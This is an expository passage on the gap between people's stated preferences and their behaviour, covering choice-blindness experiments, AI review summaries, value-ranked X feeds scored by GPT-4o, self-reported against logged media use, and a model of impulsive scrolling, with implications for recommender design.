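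Faces may also be unusually hard to describe. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) could not rule out that the way people process a face as a whole had stopped participants from putting the mismatch into words. But they also reported choice blindness for the taste of jam and the smell of tea, and Wu found it among people comparing chatbot answers.

The 13% figure measures how often participants objected to a swap, and the number who noticed may be higher. Some may have been too polite to mention what seemed to be the experimenter's mistake, or may have doubted their own memory. Measurements of people's pupils suggest that some register the swap without reporting it.

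Wu cites experiments in which swapping people's choices of faces affected their later choices, and reversing their political answers changed how they intended to vote. Politeness can't easily explain these effects, because someone who had silently noticed the error would have little reason to change how they intended to vote. At least some participants seem to have accepted the false answer as their own.

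### Whether there is a preference to report

One explanation is that people often have no settled preference and construct one when asked. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic developed this view from experiments on gambling. Suppose one bet gives a 90% chance of winning $10 and another gives a 10% chance of winning $80. Many people who choose the first bet still demand a higher price to sell the second. People pay more attention to the size of the prize when setting a price, and give more weight to the chance of winning when choosing. If they were consulting a stored ranking, they would put the bets in the same order both times.

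The opposing view is that people have stable preferences but report them imperfectly. Wilson and colleagues lean this way when they assume that people have a usual way of judging things and return to it after the effect of giving reasons wears off. On this view, choice blindness shows only that people are bad at explaining and remembering their preferences.

The two views make different predictions about what happens when someone answers more than once.

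| What the researcher does | If preferences are constructed when asked | If preferences are stable but reported imperfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the question in the same setting | Answers are similar, because the same cues are present | Answers scatter around the person's true preference |
| Repeats it in a different setting | Answers shift in a predictable direction, and items may change order | Items keep their order, apart from random error |
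| Averages many answers | The average depends on the setting | The average approaches the true preference |
| Gives the person a false record of their answer | Later answers may follow the false one | Later answers return to the original |

Both views are therefore consistent with the high test-retest correlation that Hill and colleagues found for films. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change the setting between ratings. Suppose people rate the same comedy clips twice, and their ratings correlate at 0.80 when they watch news just before both rounds, but only at 0.50 when they watch news before one round and cartoons before the other.

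If the ratings are equally spread out on each occasion and tastes haven't changed in between, these invented figures divide the variance into three parts: 50% is stable across settings, 30% (0.80 − 0.50) is repeatable but depends on what the person has just watched, and the remaining 20% is random error. Correlations don't show shifts that affect everyone equally, so the researcher would also need to compare the average ratings.

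Strict versions of either view don't fit the evidence well. If Wilson and colleagues are right that the students in the poster study returned to their original tastes, this suggests that people have some stable tastes. The lasting effects of swapped choices suggest that giving an answer can also create a preference. Most people probably have firm opinions about things they know well and make up opinions about the rest when asked. A viewer who has followed a cookery channel for years will probably give much the same answer about it in any setting, but may have no opinion on pottery videos until asked for one in a survey.

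### What shoppers said had helped them

Most of these experiments are decades old, and none involved online shopping. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether online shoppers can tell which information has changed their minds. They asked 278 adults in the United States to imagine buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. For each product, participants read the description and rated how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it, on five-point scales. They then saw either an AI summary of customer reviews or a set of four reviews, and rated the product again. Finally, they saw the other source and rated the product a third time.

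The researchers edited real Amazon summaries to make a positive and a negative version of each. They measured the influence of a source as follows:

Influence = (rating after − rating before) × direction

Influence is the change in someone's rating multiplied by +1 if the source is positive or −1 if it is negative. For example, if someone's rating falls from four to two after a negative summary, the influence is (2 − 4) × −1 = 2. On average, the AI summaries moved people's ratings by about 0.6 points in the expected direction.

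After each product, participants ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by how helpful they had been. User reviews came first, with an average rank of 1.33, compared with 2.31 for descriptions and 2.36 for AI summaries. In about two-thirds of cases, people ranked the summary and the reviews in order of how much each had influenced them. In about 28%, the summary had influenced them more but they ranked the reviews higher. The opposite error occurred in only about 5%.

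Wang and colleagues conclude that people underestimate the influence of AI summaries. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's theory, because a shopper who believes people are more trustworthy than AI has a ready-made reason for ranking the reviews first. One participant wrote, "I listen to people over AI." Participants were partly right that the reviews influenced them more, since their ratings moved further towards the reviews when the two sources disagreed.

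However, the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance and describe it as exploratory. They also asked what was helpful rather than what was influential, and a review that confirms someone's opinion may be very helpful without changing their rating. Summaries had much more influence when people saw them before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either order. Someone who saw the summary first might therefore reasonably have found the reviews more useful, even though the summary had already changed their rating.

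The size of the gap is also uncertain. People ranked the summary above the reviews in only 15.6% of cases, so most of their errors were bound to be ranking the reviews too high. According to the paper, summaries had the greater influence in about 27% to 28% of cases. This is hard to reconcile with the 28% of cases in which people wrongly ranked the reviews higher, since it leaves almost none in which they correctly ranked the summary higher.

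Participants did have some insight into what influenced them. Within a single product, they tended to give better ranks to sources that had influenced them more, with correlations of about 0.22 to 0.25 in magnitude. The true relationship may be stronger, because each measure of influence is the difference between two ratings and contains the random error in both. But the purchases were imaginary and the edited summaries were more one-sided than real ones, so the results may not carry over to people spending their own money.

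### Using the verdict without the explanation

A verdict on one item is the safest of these answers for a ranking system to use. A viewer who says they disliked a clip of councillors shouting is reporting something they know better than anyone else. They don't need to explain why, because with enough verdicts the platform can compare clips with and without shouting, or long clips with short ones, and estimate which features go with low ratings.

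The jam and poster experiments suggest that platforms should ask users for a verdict before asking why or going into detailed questions. A platform that wants to know whether people will still be glad they saw something should also ask again later.

A platform does better to treat a stated reason as a suggestion to test. If the viewer says the clip was too long, the platform could show them shorter clips of councillors shouting and longer clips of calmer meetings. If they dislike the short clips and enjoy the long ones, length was not the problem. Some reasons are so obvious that they hardly need testing, as when a viewer rejects a video because it is in a language they don't speak.

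A general rule, such as "show me less politics", is riskier because the viewer is both giving a reason (politics is what they dislike) and making a prediction (they will dislike it in future). A platform can check this by following the rule but occasionally showing a political video and asking what the viewer thought of it. If the viewer consistently enjoys videos about their own town council, the rule was probably too broad, and the platform could ask whether they want an exception for local news. It shouldn't make the exception without asking, because people can have good reasons to avoid things they enjoy.

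## Whether people can recognise their values in a feed

A request for more tolerance or tradition in a feed is harder to carry out than a request for less politics. Most people can tell whether a post is about politics, but with values the system has to classify which posts express tolerance, and the person has to judge whether it chose well. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, tested whether people can recognise a feed ranked by values. They re-ranked people's own X feeds by values those people held or had chosen, showed each person the new feed beside X's version, and asked which was which. Recognisability is the share of these blind comparisons that people get right.

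### Schwartz's 19 values

The list of values comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defines a value as a goal that guides a person across many situations and matters more to some people than to others. He places 19 values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as caring and equality, come from similar motives, while values on opposite sides, such as caring and achievement, tend to conflict. The circle has four main groups, given here with plain names for the values.

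| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Caring, dependability, equality, nature, tolerance |
| Conservation | Personal security, security of society, tradition, obeying rules, avoiding upsetting others, humility |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power, wealth, reputation |
| Openness to change | Independent thought, independent action, novelty, pleasure |

Conservation here means keeping things as they are and has nothing to do with nature.

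Researchers use the Portrait Values Questionnaire to find out which values a person holds. According to *Worldviews and the role of social values that underlie them*, it consists of 57 short descriptions of people, three for each value. One might describe someone who thinks it is important to look after close friends. Respondents say how much they resemble each person, usually on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me".

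Some people say that nearly every description is like them. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting a person's average answer from their score for each value. *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data (instructions for the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire)* (2016), the scoring manual, calls this centring. The centred scores measure how important each value is to a person relative to their other values. Someone who rates all 19 values equally highly gets zero for each, which is reasonable for ranking because a feed can't put everything first.

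Answers to related questions tend to agree. *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults*, which used a Polish version, reports Cronbach's alphas from 0.81 to 0.90 for the four groups. This statistic measures how consistently people answer a set of related questions, with 1 as the maximum. It comes from a single sitting, so it doesn't show whether people would give the same answers a month later.

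### Ranking by values

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o, to score each post from 0 to 6 on every value. The model received the post's text, images and link descriptions, a definition of each value and two examples that the researchers had scored themselves. Each value also has a weight for each user, from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more). The system then calculates:

Post score = Σ (weight × value score)

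This formula has the same form as X's own, but uses values in place of predicted actions. The system sorts posts by score and keeps X's original order for ties.

One post that the researchers published with its scores is by someone who became a vice-president at Amazon. The writer says a series of managers fought to get them promoted and paid more, and offers to explain the method. GPT-4o gave the post 6 for achievement, 5 for independent action, 4 for independent thought, 3 for power, 2 each for novelty, reputation and humility, and 1 for pleasure. Suppose Ana wants to read about other people's success but dislikes displays of power, while Ben wants more humility and less achievement and power.

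| Value | Post's score | Ana's weight | Adds for Ana | Ben's weight | Adds for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 6 | 1 | 6 | −0.5 | −3 |
| Independent action | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Power | 3 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1 | −3 |
| Humility | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | | | 7 | | −4 |

Another published post, which praises the team behind a Tesla computing centre, scored 5 for achievement and 2 for novelty. Its weighted score is 5 with Ana's weights and −2.5 with Ben's, so Ana would see the Amazon post above the Tesla post, and Ben would see the reverse.

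Some of the scores are debatable. Ben may see no humility in a post about the author's rise to vice-president, and GPT-4o scored the post 0 for wealth even though higher pay is part of the story.

The scale also doesn't distinguish between a post that contradicts a value and one that has nothing to do with it, since both score 0 for that value. If Ben turns up tolerance, tolerant posts will rise, but a bigoted post will score no lower than one about the weather.

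### Two blind tests

For the first experiment, 141 American X users installed a browser extension that collected posts from their For You feeds, then filled in the questionnaire. Each person made four comparisons, one for each of their four highest-ranked values among those that appeared in at least one of the collected posts. For each comparison, the researchers ranked up to about 270 posts by that value alone. They showed the top twenty beside the top twenty in X's order, without labels and with the sides chosen at random, and asked which feed contained more content reflecting the value.

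People chose correctly in 76.1% of the 564 comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The rate varied widely, as this selection of values shows.

| Value | Comparisons | Correct | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying rules | 16 | 93.8% | 81% to 100% |
| Nature | 10 | 90.0% | 60% to 100% |
| Caring | 39 | 89.7% | 80% to 97% |
| Equality | 55 | 89.1% | 82% to 96% |
| Independent thought | 84 | 72.6% | 63% to 81% |
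| Pleasure | 39 | 69.2% | 54% to 82% |
| Novelty | 18 | 66.7% | 44% to 89% |
| Independent action | 71 | 62.0% | 51% to 73% |
| Avoiding upsetting others | 17 | 47.1% | 24% to 71% |

Many of these figures come from very few comparisons, so the exact order is unreliable. But the two values people most often ranked near the top, independent thought and independent action, were among the harder ones to recognise. A service that ranked content by users' most important values would often be using values they have trouble recognising.

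Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that some values are easier to understand than others, and that X's feed already contains so much novelty and pleasure that ranking by those values changes little. Some values may also be hard to see in writing. People can express a love of nature by praising a forest in a post, but those who avoid upsetting others show it mainly by what they don't post.

The rule for ties could also have made some feeds hard to tell apart. If only two of the 270 posts express tradition, the other 268 tie at zero and stay in X's order, so the "tradition" feed is X's feed with those two posts moved to the top. Someone who understands tradition could still fail to tell the two feeds apart.

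In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Everyone saw all 19 sliders, but while some people could change all of them, the researchers limited others to between one and five. People watched their feed change as they moved the sliders. Then, in four comparisons using new posts, they said which feed followed their settings.

Overall, people chose correctly 63.4% of the time. The figure was 72.6% for people who had changed one slider and 61.5% for those who had changed more than one. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, but they found a similar drop when they compared people by how many sliders they could change. Changing more than two sliders made no significant further difference.

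Mixed settings probably produce feeds with a less obvious theme. Suppose Ana sets caring, tradition and achievement all to 1. A post that scores 6 for caring and 0 for the other two ties with one that scores 2 for each of the three values. She would easily see why the first is there, but the second might look like any other post.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also asked 69 other people to compare their value-ranked feed with the same posts in random order. When people could change all 19 sliders, they correctly identified the value-ranked feed 69.4% of the time, compared with 61.0% when the alternative was X's ranking. X's ranking may already reflect some of what users value, which would make it harder to tell apart from the value-ranked feed. But these groups had only 37 and 47 people, so the difference could be due to chance.

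### How much was guesswork

Someone who can't tell two feeds apart will still pick the right one half the time. Suppose that people recognise the feed in some share of comparisons and guess in the rest. The share correct is then the share recognised plus half of the remainder, which gives:

Share recognised = 2 × share correct − 1

| Comparison | Correct | Recognised after correction |
|---|---|---|
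| First experiment, one value | 76.1% | 52% |
| Second experiment, one slider changed | 72.6% | 45% |
| Second experiment, several sliders changed | 61.5% | 23% |
| Second experiment, everyone | 63.4% | 27% |

On this reading, people recognised a feed ranked by one of their main values about half the time, and a feed that followed their own slider settings about a quarter of the time.

The correction assumes that people who don't recognise a feed have an even chance of picking the right one. Placing the feeds at random helps ensure this, because someone who always chooses the left one will be right about half the time. But someone who misunderstands a value, for example by taking "independent action" to mean political protest, could pick the wrong feed every time. If some people do this, the corrected figure of 52% is the share who recognise the feed minus the share who are misled, so the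 true share who recognise it is higher.

It also assumes that people either recognise a feed or have no idea. But someone may choose a feed based on a vague impression that it is more caring. The calculation for putting two films in the wrong order then applies in reverse. If errors in these impressions follow a bell curve, 76.1% correct means that the average difference between the feeds was about as large as the standard deviation of the error in a person's impression of one feed. At 63.4%, the difference was about half as large.

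The 52% is a share of comparisons, not of people. If 52% of people always recognised their feeds and the rest always guessed, about 55% would get all four comparisons right. Only 36.8% did, which is close to the 34% expected if everyone had a 76.1% chance of getting each comparison right. Most people therefore probably recognised some of their values and missed others.

### What people were recognising

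In the first experiment, people didn't need to hold a value to answer correctly. Someone with no interest in nature could see which feed had more posts about forests. The result shows that the system can find posts that express a value and that people can often spot them when given a definition, but it's weaker evidence that people know their own values.

The second experiment comes closer, because people had to look for the effect of their own settings. But in the feeds of people who could change all 19 sliders, re-ranking brought in more value-laden posts of every kind, with the largest increase for the self-transcendence group. Someone could have picked the more earnest feed without recognising the particular mix they had asked for. Comparing the feed with a random order doesn't rule this out, since the random feed would also look less earnest. A stricter test would show a person two value-ranked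 feeds, one based on their own settings and the other on a stranger's.

When people chose the wrong feed, the classifier may have been at fault. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) trained 1,079 people on the definitions of the values, then had each person rate the values expressed in 30 posts from X. The average correlation between two people's ratings of the same post was only 0.201. Between a person's ratings and those of GPT-4o, which was given no examples, it was 0.165. These figures exaggerate the disagreement, because most values are absent from most posts, and changing one score from 0 to 1 can alter the rank order considerably.

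The model does better when it is judged by the size of its errors. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared their classifier with human ratings of about 4,500 posts. On average, its scores were 0.95 points from the average human rating, while individual raters were 1.07 points from the average of the others. The many zero ratings help keep the classifier's error low, since it's easy to be right about a value that is plainly absent. A classifier that is close to the average reader can also still be wrong about a particular reader.

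Readers seem to differ partly because of their own values. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement and novelty, Epstein and colleagues found that how strongly people held a value predicted whether they saw it in a post. So a disagreement between Ben and the classifier about humility does not have to mean that Ben read carelessly or that the classifier is faulty. They therefore trained a model on posts that people largely agreed about, then adjusted it to each person using their answers to 25 extra questions. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.334 with individuals' ratings, which is an improvement, but a service would have to persuade users to answer the questions.

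People can disagree about the values in single posts and still recognise a value in a whole feed. Caring was among the values with the largest disagreements over individual posts, yet people picked out the caring feed 89.7% of the time. A feed of twenty posts gives a person many chances to notice a pattern, and errors about individual posts partly cancel out, as they do when a service averages ratings.

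A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a person's impression of a feed is the average of their impressions of twenty posts, each with an independent error. Someone who picks the right feed 76% of the time would then pick the right post only about 56% of the time if they saw one from each feed. Real feeds may not fit this model, because one striking post may determine which feed a person picks. Even so, the experiments can't show that people would agree with the system's score for any particular post.

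The researchers also did not ask people which feed they preferred. A person could correctly identify the feed with more tradition in it and find it dull, or like it that evening and reject it on reflection. Recognising the feed shows that the setting had a visible effect, but not that the person wanted that effect.

People's slider settings suggest that what they value in life differs from what they want in a feed. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared the settings of the 47 people who could change all 19 sliders with the same people's questionnaire scores. Each person's correlation was calculated separately; the average was 0.39, and 93.6% were positive. Some of the difference between settings and scores is probably random error, since each person's correlation rests on at most 19 pairs of numbers. But people had filled in the questionnaire just before setting the sliders, which may have encouraged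 them to be consistent.

Interviews suggest that people's slider settings can differ from their questionnaire answers for reasons other than error. The researchers asked 13 people, recruited through university mailing lists, to explain their choices as they set the sliders. One cared about nature but turned down the nature slider because they expected people on Twitter to amplify the worst of any discussion of it. Another turned up achievement to get more posts about AI. Neither had misreported their values, but a system that ranked posts by their questionnaire answers would have given both the wrong feed.

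### Values in X's own ranking

The blind tests compare value-ranked feeds with X's ranking, but they do not show whether X's ranking suits or conflicts with users' values. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues examined this in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), using feeds collected from 715 American X users in September and October 2024. For each user, they took posts from the accounts the user followed and estimated how the values in a post related to X's promotion of it in the For You feed. They scored the posts with the personalised method from *Whose Values?*.

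X tended to promote posts that expressed conservation values (coefficient 0.133) and, more weakly, openness to change (0.034). It tended to demote posts that expressed self-enhancement (−0.036) and self-transcendence (−0.054). Epstein and colleagues also correlated people's own values with the values in the posts they followed, the values X promoted and the values in the posts they reacted to. A positive correlation means that the values people rank highly also rank highly in the posts.

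| Compared with people's own values | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they follow | 0.302 | – | – |
| Values X promoted | −0.150 | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values they thought X promoted | – | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Posts they reposted | – | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they liked | – | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they replied to | – | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People followed accounts that broadly matched their values, but the posts X selected from those accounts correlated slightly negatively with their values. A replication again found a negative correlation for Democrats (−0.199), but a small positive one for Republicans (0.037). The evidence for a mismatch is therefore much stronger for Democrats.

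People in both parties thought X promoted values slightly like their own, but in the main study it promoted values slightly unlike their own. They may recognise values more easily when they see two feeds side by side than when they see only their usual feed.

The −0.150 describes which values X favoured when selecting posts, not how well the whole For You feed matches a person's values. The feed could still match them fairly well if the posts available for selection already did and X changed the mix only slightly. The paper also appears to use one set of promotion figures for everyone. If so, the gap between the parties may mean that Democrats care less about the conservation values X promotes to all users, rather than that X treats them differently.

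Comparing promoted posts with other posts from followed accounts separates X's selection from users' own choice of whom to follow. If someone follows only gardeners, the many gardening posts in their feed don't count as promotion. But the comparison leaves out posts from accounts the person doesn't follow, which X also puts in the For You feed, so it can't show whether those posts reduce or increase the mismatch.

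The study cannot show that X promoted posts because of their values, either. X may have selected posts about law and order because they were newer, more popular or more likely to have a video. Epstein told 404 Media that the study was observational (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026). The researchers also inferred what suited people from their general values, whereas *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compared X's timelines using users' stated preferences for individual tweets.

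A randomised experiment can separate the effect of a feed from the habits of the people who use it. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions*, researchers randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving people to the algorithmic feed increased their engagement and shifted their political opinions in a conservative direction. Political opinions are not the same as Schwartz's values, however, so this result does not establish that the ranking affects those values.

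Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain the mismatch. People liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but Democrats replied slightly more often to posts that didn't. In the ranking weights Twitter released in 2023, a predicted reply counted far more than a predicted like. A Democrat who argues with posts about tougher policing could therefore see more of them, argue again and see still more.

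The evidence for this loop is thin. Epstein and colleagues recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people over 24 hours. Only 6.8% of these, about 65, were replies, and they were divided between supporters of different parties. The researchers call for a larger causal test. Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* goes further than the data when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Users were less likely to like or repost such content, and likes and reposts made up most of the recorded engagement.

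X may also have changed since 2024. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, said in response to the 404 Media article that the system no longer favours replies in this way. He agreed that predicted replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", and said that X had recently boosted predicted replies fifteenfold for friends' posts, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If he is right, angry replies had more influence on the feeds in the study than they do on feeds now.

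## Self-reports compared with behaviour

How closely Democrats' behaviour on X matched their values depended on whether researchers counted likes or replies. In other comparisons between self-reports and behaviour, the choice of measure can also make the gap look small or large. The gap alone doesn't show whether the self-report or the behaviour is the better guide to what people want.

Researchers usually compare self-reports with behaviour in one of three ways. Some compare the interests people declare in a profile with the topics they click on. Some ask people about individual items and check whether they engage with the ones they say they want, as an audit of Twitter did with users' own timelines. Others ask people how long they used a service and compare the estimate with an automatic log kept by the phone or website.

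Only the questions about time have a correct answer. Someone who says they spent an hour on Facebook when they spent two has made a mistake. But if someone says they want science news and then clicks on celebrity news, either the statement or the click may be a poor guide to what they want, or both may be good guides to different things.

### Remembered use against logs

Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies Between Logged and Self-Reported Digital…*, combined studies that measured people's media use, mostly on phones, through both self-reports and logs. Across 66 comparisons from 44 studies, the average correlation between the two measures was 0.38. People who reported more use tended to use more, but the measures shared only about 14% of their variance.

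Even when averaged across a group, estimates were within 5% of the logged average in only three of 49 comparisons. They were too high in 23 and too low in 23, so there is no simple correction, such as subtracting a fifth from everyone's answer.

These two results describe different kinds of error. Suppose three people use an app for 30, 60 and 90 minutes a day. If they report 60, 120 and 180 minutes, the correlation between reported and actual use is perfect even though every estimate is double the true figure. If they report 90, 60 and 30 minutes, the average is right but the correlation is −1. A company could identify its heaviest users from the first set of answers but not from the second.

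Logs also contain errors. Some count an app running in the background as use, and a log from one phone misses anything the person does on a laptop. Random errors of this kind lower the measured correlation, but probably not by much. If they made up 20% of the variance in the logs, correcting for them would raise the correlation from 0.38 to only about 0.42.

Questionnaires about problematic use correlated less closely with logged use, at 0.25 on average. This only partly counts against them, because one person can feel bad about twenty minutes a day while another is content with three hours. Parry and colleagues accept that these questionnaires measure something other than the amount of use, and warn researchers against substituting them for measures of it.

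The errors in time estimates may also be systematic, which is a more serious problem. In one of the studies in the review, people's inaccuracy was related to their well-being. If unhappy people overestimate their use more than happy people do, heavy users will appear unhappier in a survey even when they aren't.

Media use is hard to remember because it consists of many short episodes mixed in with other activities. A person can lose count of the videos they watched and still know that they enjoyed them, so errors in reported use don't show that people don't know what they like. A platform also doesn't need to ask how long people watched, since it has the logs. The errors matter more for a question such as "Do you spend too much time here?", because the answer depends partly on how much time the person thinks they spend.

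### Declared interests against clicks

In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) studied records from a mobile news app from January to June 2026. For 698 users, the records included both an interest profile and clicks on articles whose category was known.

One way to compare them is to check whether the category a person clicked most often was among their declared interests. It was for 77.22% of users. Park also took each person's three most-clicked categories, or fewer if they had clicked on fewer, and calculated how far this set overlapped with the set of declared interests:

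Overlap = number of categories in both sets ÷ number of categories in either set

This overlap is the Jaccard index, which is 1 when the sets are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. Suppose Maya declares an interest in politics, science, sport and culture, but clicks most on politics, then crime, then weather. Only one of the six categories, politics, is in both sets, so her overlap is 1 ÷ 6, or about 0.17. Her score is low even though the simpler measure would count her as consistent, because her top category is one of her declared interests. The average overlap for the app's users was 0.2283.

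The figure is low partly because many people could not have scored close to 1. If Maya's three most-clicked categories had been politics, science and sport, all of which she declared, her overlap would still have been only 0.75. Someone who declares nine interests can't score above 0.33. Someone who declares four interests but has clicked on only one article can't score above 0.25, because they have only one clicked category. Consistent with this, the average overlap was higher, at 0.30, among the 302 users with at least five clicks.

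Both measures also need a comparison with chance. Park recalculated them twice, first assigning each person another user's interests, then assigning a random set of the same size in which popular interests were more likely to appear.

| Measure | Person's own interests | Another user's interests | Random interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most-clicked category was a declared interest | 77.2% | 61.5% | 54.8% |
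| Average overlap | 0.228 | 0.161 | 0.137 |

Another user's declared interests would have included the person's favourite category 61.5% of the time, probably because users of the app mostly read the same things, with a single category receiving 69% of all clicks. The 77% is therefore only about 1.25 times what another user's interests would achieve, while the 0.23, which looks weaker, is about 1.4 times. On either measure, declared interests give some, but limited, information about what people go on to read.

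The gap also grows when the comparison is more detailed. The app stores a weight for each category and publisher in a user's profile, and Park compared these weights with the user's clicks using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the proportions match exactly and 0 when they don't overlap. The average was 0.452 for categories and 0.080 for publishers. The figures aren't directly comparable because there are far more publishers than categories, but the publisher figure alone would make profiles look almost useless.

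Some of the mismatch may come from the app rather than its users. About 65% of clicks came from headline sections, where users presumably chose from what the app showed them, and another 14% came from category tabs, where they had picked the topic themselves. The category users clicked most in the tabs had an average weight of 0.195 in their profiles, compared with 0.122 for the category they clicked most among the headlines. People who use the tabs may have firmer interests, but people probably also follow their interests more closely when the app makes it easy.

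The records have two limits that bias the comparison in opposite directions. Park had only the latest version of each profile, so a user who had edited their interests to match their reading would look more consistent than they had been at the start. The records also show only which articles people opened, not whether they read them. If Maya opened a crime story because of a misleading headline and closed it after a sentence, the click would still count as evidence that she wants crime news.

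### Twenty young adults and ten coins

Researchers can control what people see by comparing self-reports with behaviour on individual posts. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia gave young Americans one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react to whatever caught their attention. The participants then saw eight different posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them to show how much similar content they wanted in their ideal feed.

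Half of the posts came from low-quality sources, such as conspiracy pages, highly partisan pages and outlets rated poorly by NewsGuard, which scores news sources for reliability. The researchers counted a gap when someone engaged with a post from one of these sources but gave it no more than one coin. The final group of 20 participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but did not engage with them significantly more.

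Kim and colleagues wanted to interview people about the gap, so they excluded the four who didn't have one. The study can therefore help to explain gaps, but it can't show how common they are.

Of the 38 people who were otherwise eligible at recruitment, 34 had a gap, but this is not a reliable estimate of how common gaps are because the definition was easy to meet. With ten coins to divide among eight posts, someone who liked every kind of post equally would have to give most of them a single coin. If that person then reacted to a partisan post, they could count as having a gap despite having no objection to partisan posts.

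For the interviews, each participant chose one of three fictional users, such as a 24-year-old liberal activist, and built an ideal feed for that person from 15 posts. The researchers then showed the same posts ranked by their original engagement on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled this ranking less than random feeds did and had more trustworthy sources near the top. Most participants were more satisfied with the feed they had built, but people are likely to think well of a feed they have just spent part of an hour building and explaining.

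When asked why people engage with things they don't value, participants mostly blamed the platforms, saying that algorithms promote provocative posts because these attract attention and make money. This may be true of real feeds, but it doesn't directly explain the participants' own behaviour in the survey, where the researchers had chosen the eight posts. Habits learned on real platforms may have carried over to the survey. Participants may also have given a cause that merely seemed plausible, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did when explaining their choice of stockings.

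One participant recalled that liking a single conspiracy post had once filled their feed with others. This illustrates how a ranking system can widen an existing gap between self-reports and behaviour, but it doesn't explain why the participant liked the first post.

Four of the 20 participants built feeds much like the one ranked by engagement. Two did so deliberately, reasoning as a company that wants people to stay on the site. The other two wanted an educational, trustworthy feed but didn't know which outlets were reliable, so they favoured posts that grabbed attention. Their choices departed from their values because they lacked knowledge, not self-control. An observer could not have told the two pairs apart from the finished feeds alone.

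The researchers also tried to limit social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make oneself look good. In the survey, they never described a post as divisive or asked directly whether people wanted such content, and in the interviews they had people make choices for someone else. But people may choose differently for others than for themselves. Someone may think a student ought to see balanced political news, for example, and still want jokes in their own feed. The coin task was about people's own ideal feeds, and the rankings it implied were closer to the feeds participants built than to the engagement ranking. This is reassuring, but a wish to seem responsible could have influenced both the coin task and the feeds participants built.

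### What people say should spread

Social desirability bias is harder to avoid when a survey asks about divisive content by name. In *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content*, Rathje, Robertson and colleagues (2024) asked 511 people, chosen to match the American population by age, gender and ethnicity, what they thought goes viral and what should. Respondents believed divisive content, moral outrage and negative content were likely to spread, but did not think platforms should amplify divisive content.

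Sharing behaviour looks very different from what users report. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed about 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts from news outlets and members of Congress. Users shared posts about the opposing political side about twice as often as posts about their own.

The survey and the sharing data come from different people, so they can't show that individuals share what they disapprove of. A small number of enthusiasts can account for most of the shares. For example, if ninety of a hundred users dislike attacks on the other party and never share them, while the other ten enjoy such attacks and share ten a day each, the group produces a hundred shares a day of content that 90% of its members disapprove of. Nobody in this example has acted against their stated preference. Some of the young adults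 Kim and colleagues interviewed made a similar point about highly opinionated users. To find out whether individuals contradict themselves, researchers would need to link each person's answers to that person's shares.

Whether something should go viral is also a question about what is good for the public. Someone can enjoy an unfair joke about a politician and still think it shouldn't reach ten million people. Their answer is honest, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a request to remove such jokes from their own feed.

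### How people can watch more and gain less

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model how a user's engagement can differ from the value they get. They compare a feed to a bowl of crisps at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may want the host to refill it or to take it away.

The model divides a person into two decision-makers, one impulsive and one deliberate. Whenever an item appeals to the impulsive one, the person goes on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the deliberate one decides whether to continue. It gains value from the items until it has had enough, and then further items are worth nothing to it. It also decides whether to open the app, knowing that impulse may keep the person there too long.

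Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item while the person still wants more.
- W is the value of whatever the person could be doing instead of viewing an item.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the deliberate side still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item triggers the impulse to continue.

If the person opens the app, the expected results are:

Items viewed = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

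Net value to the person = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

In each formula, the first part covers the items the person wants to see. The second part covers the extra items they view on impulse, each of which subtracts W because they could be doing something else.

In the following example, v is 2 and W is 1.

| Feed | q | p | Items viewed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
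| Holds the person's interest for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Harder still | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Hardest | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

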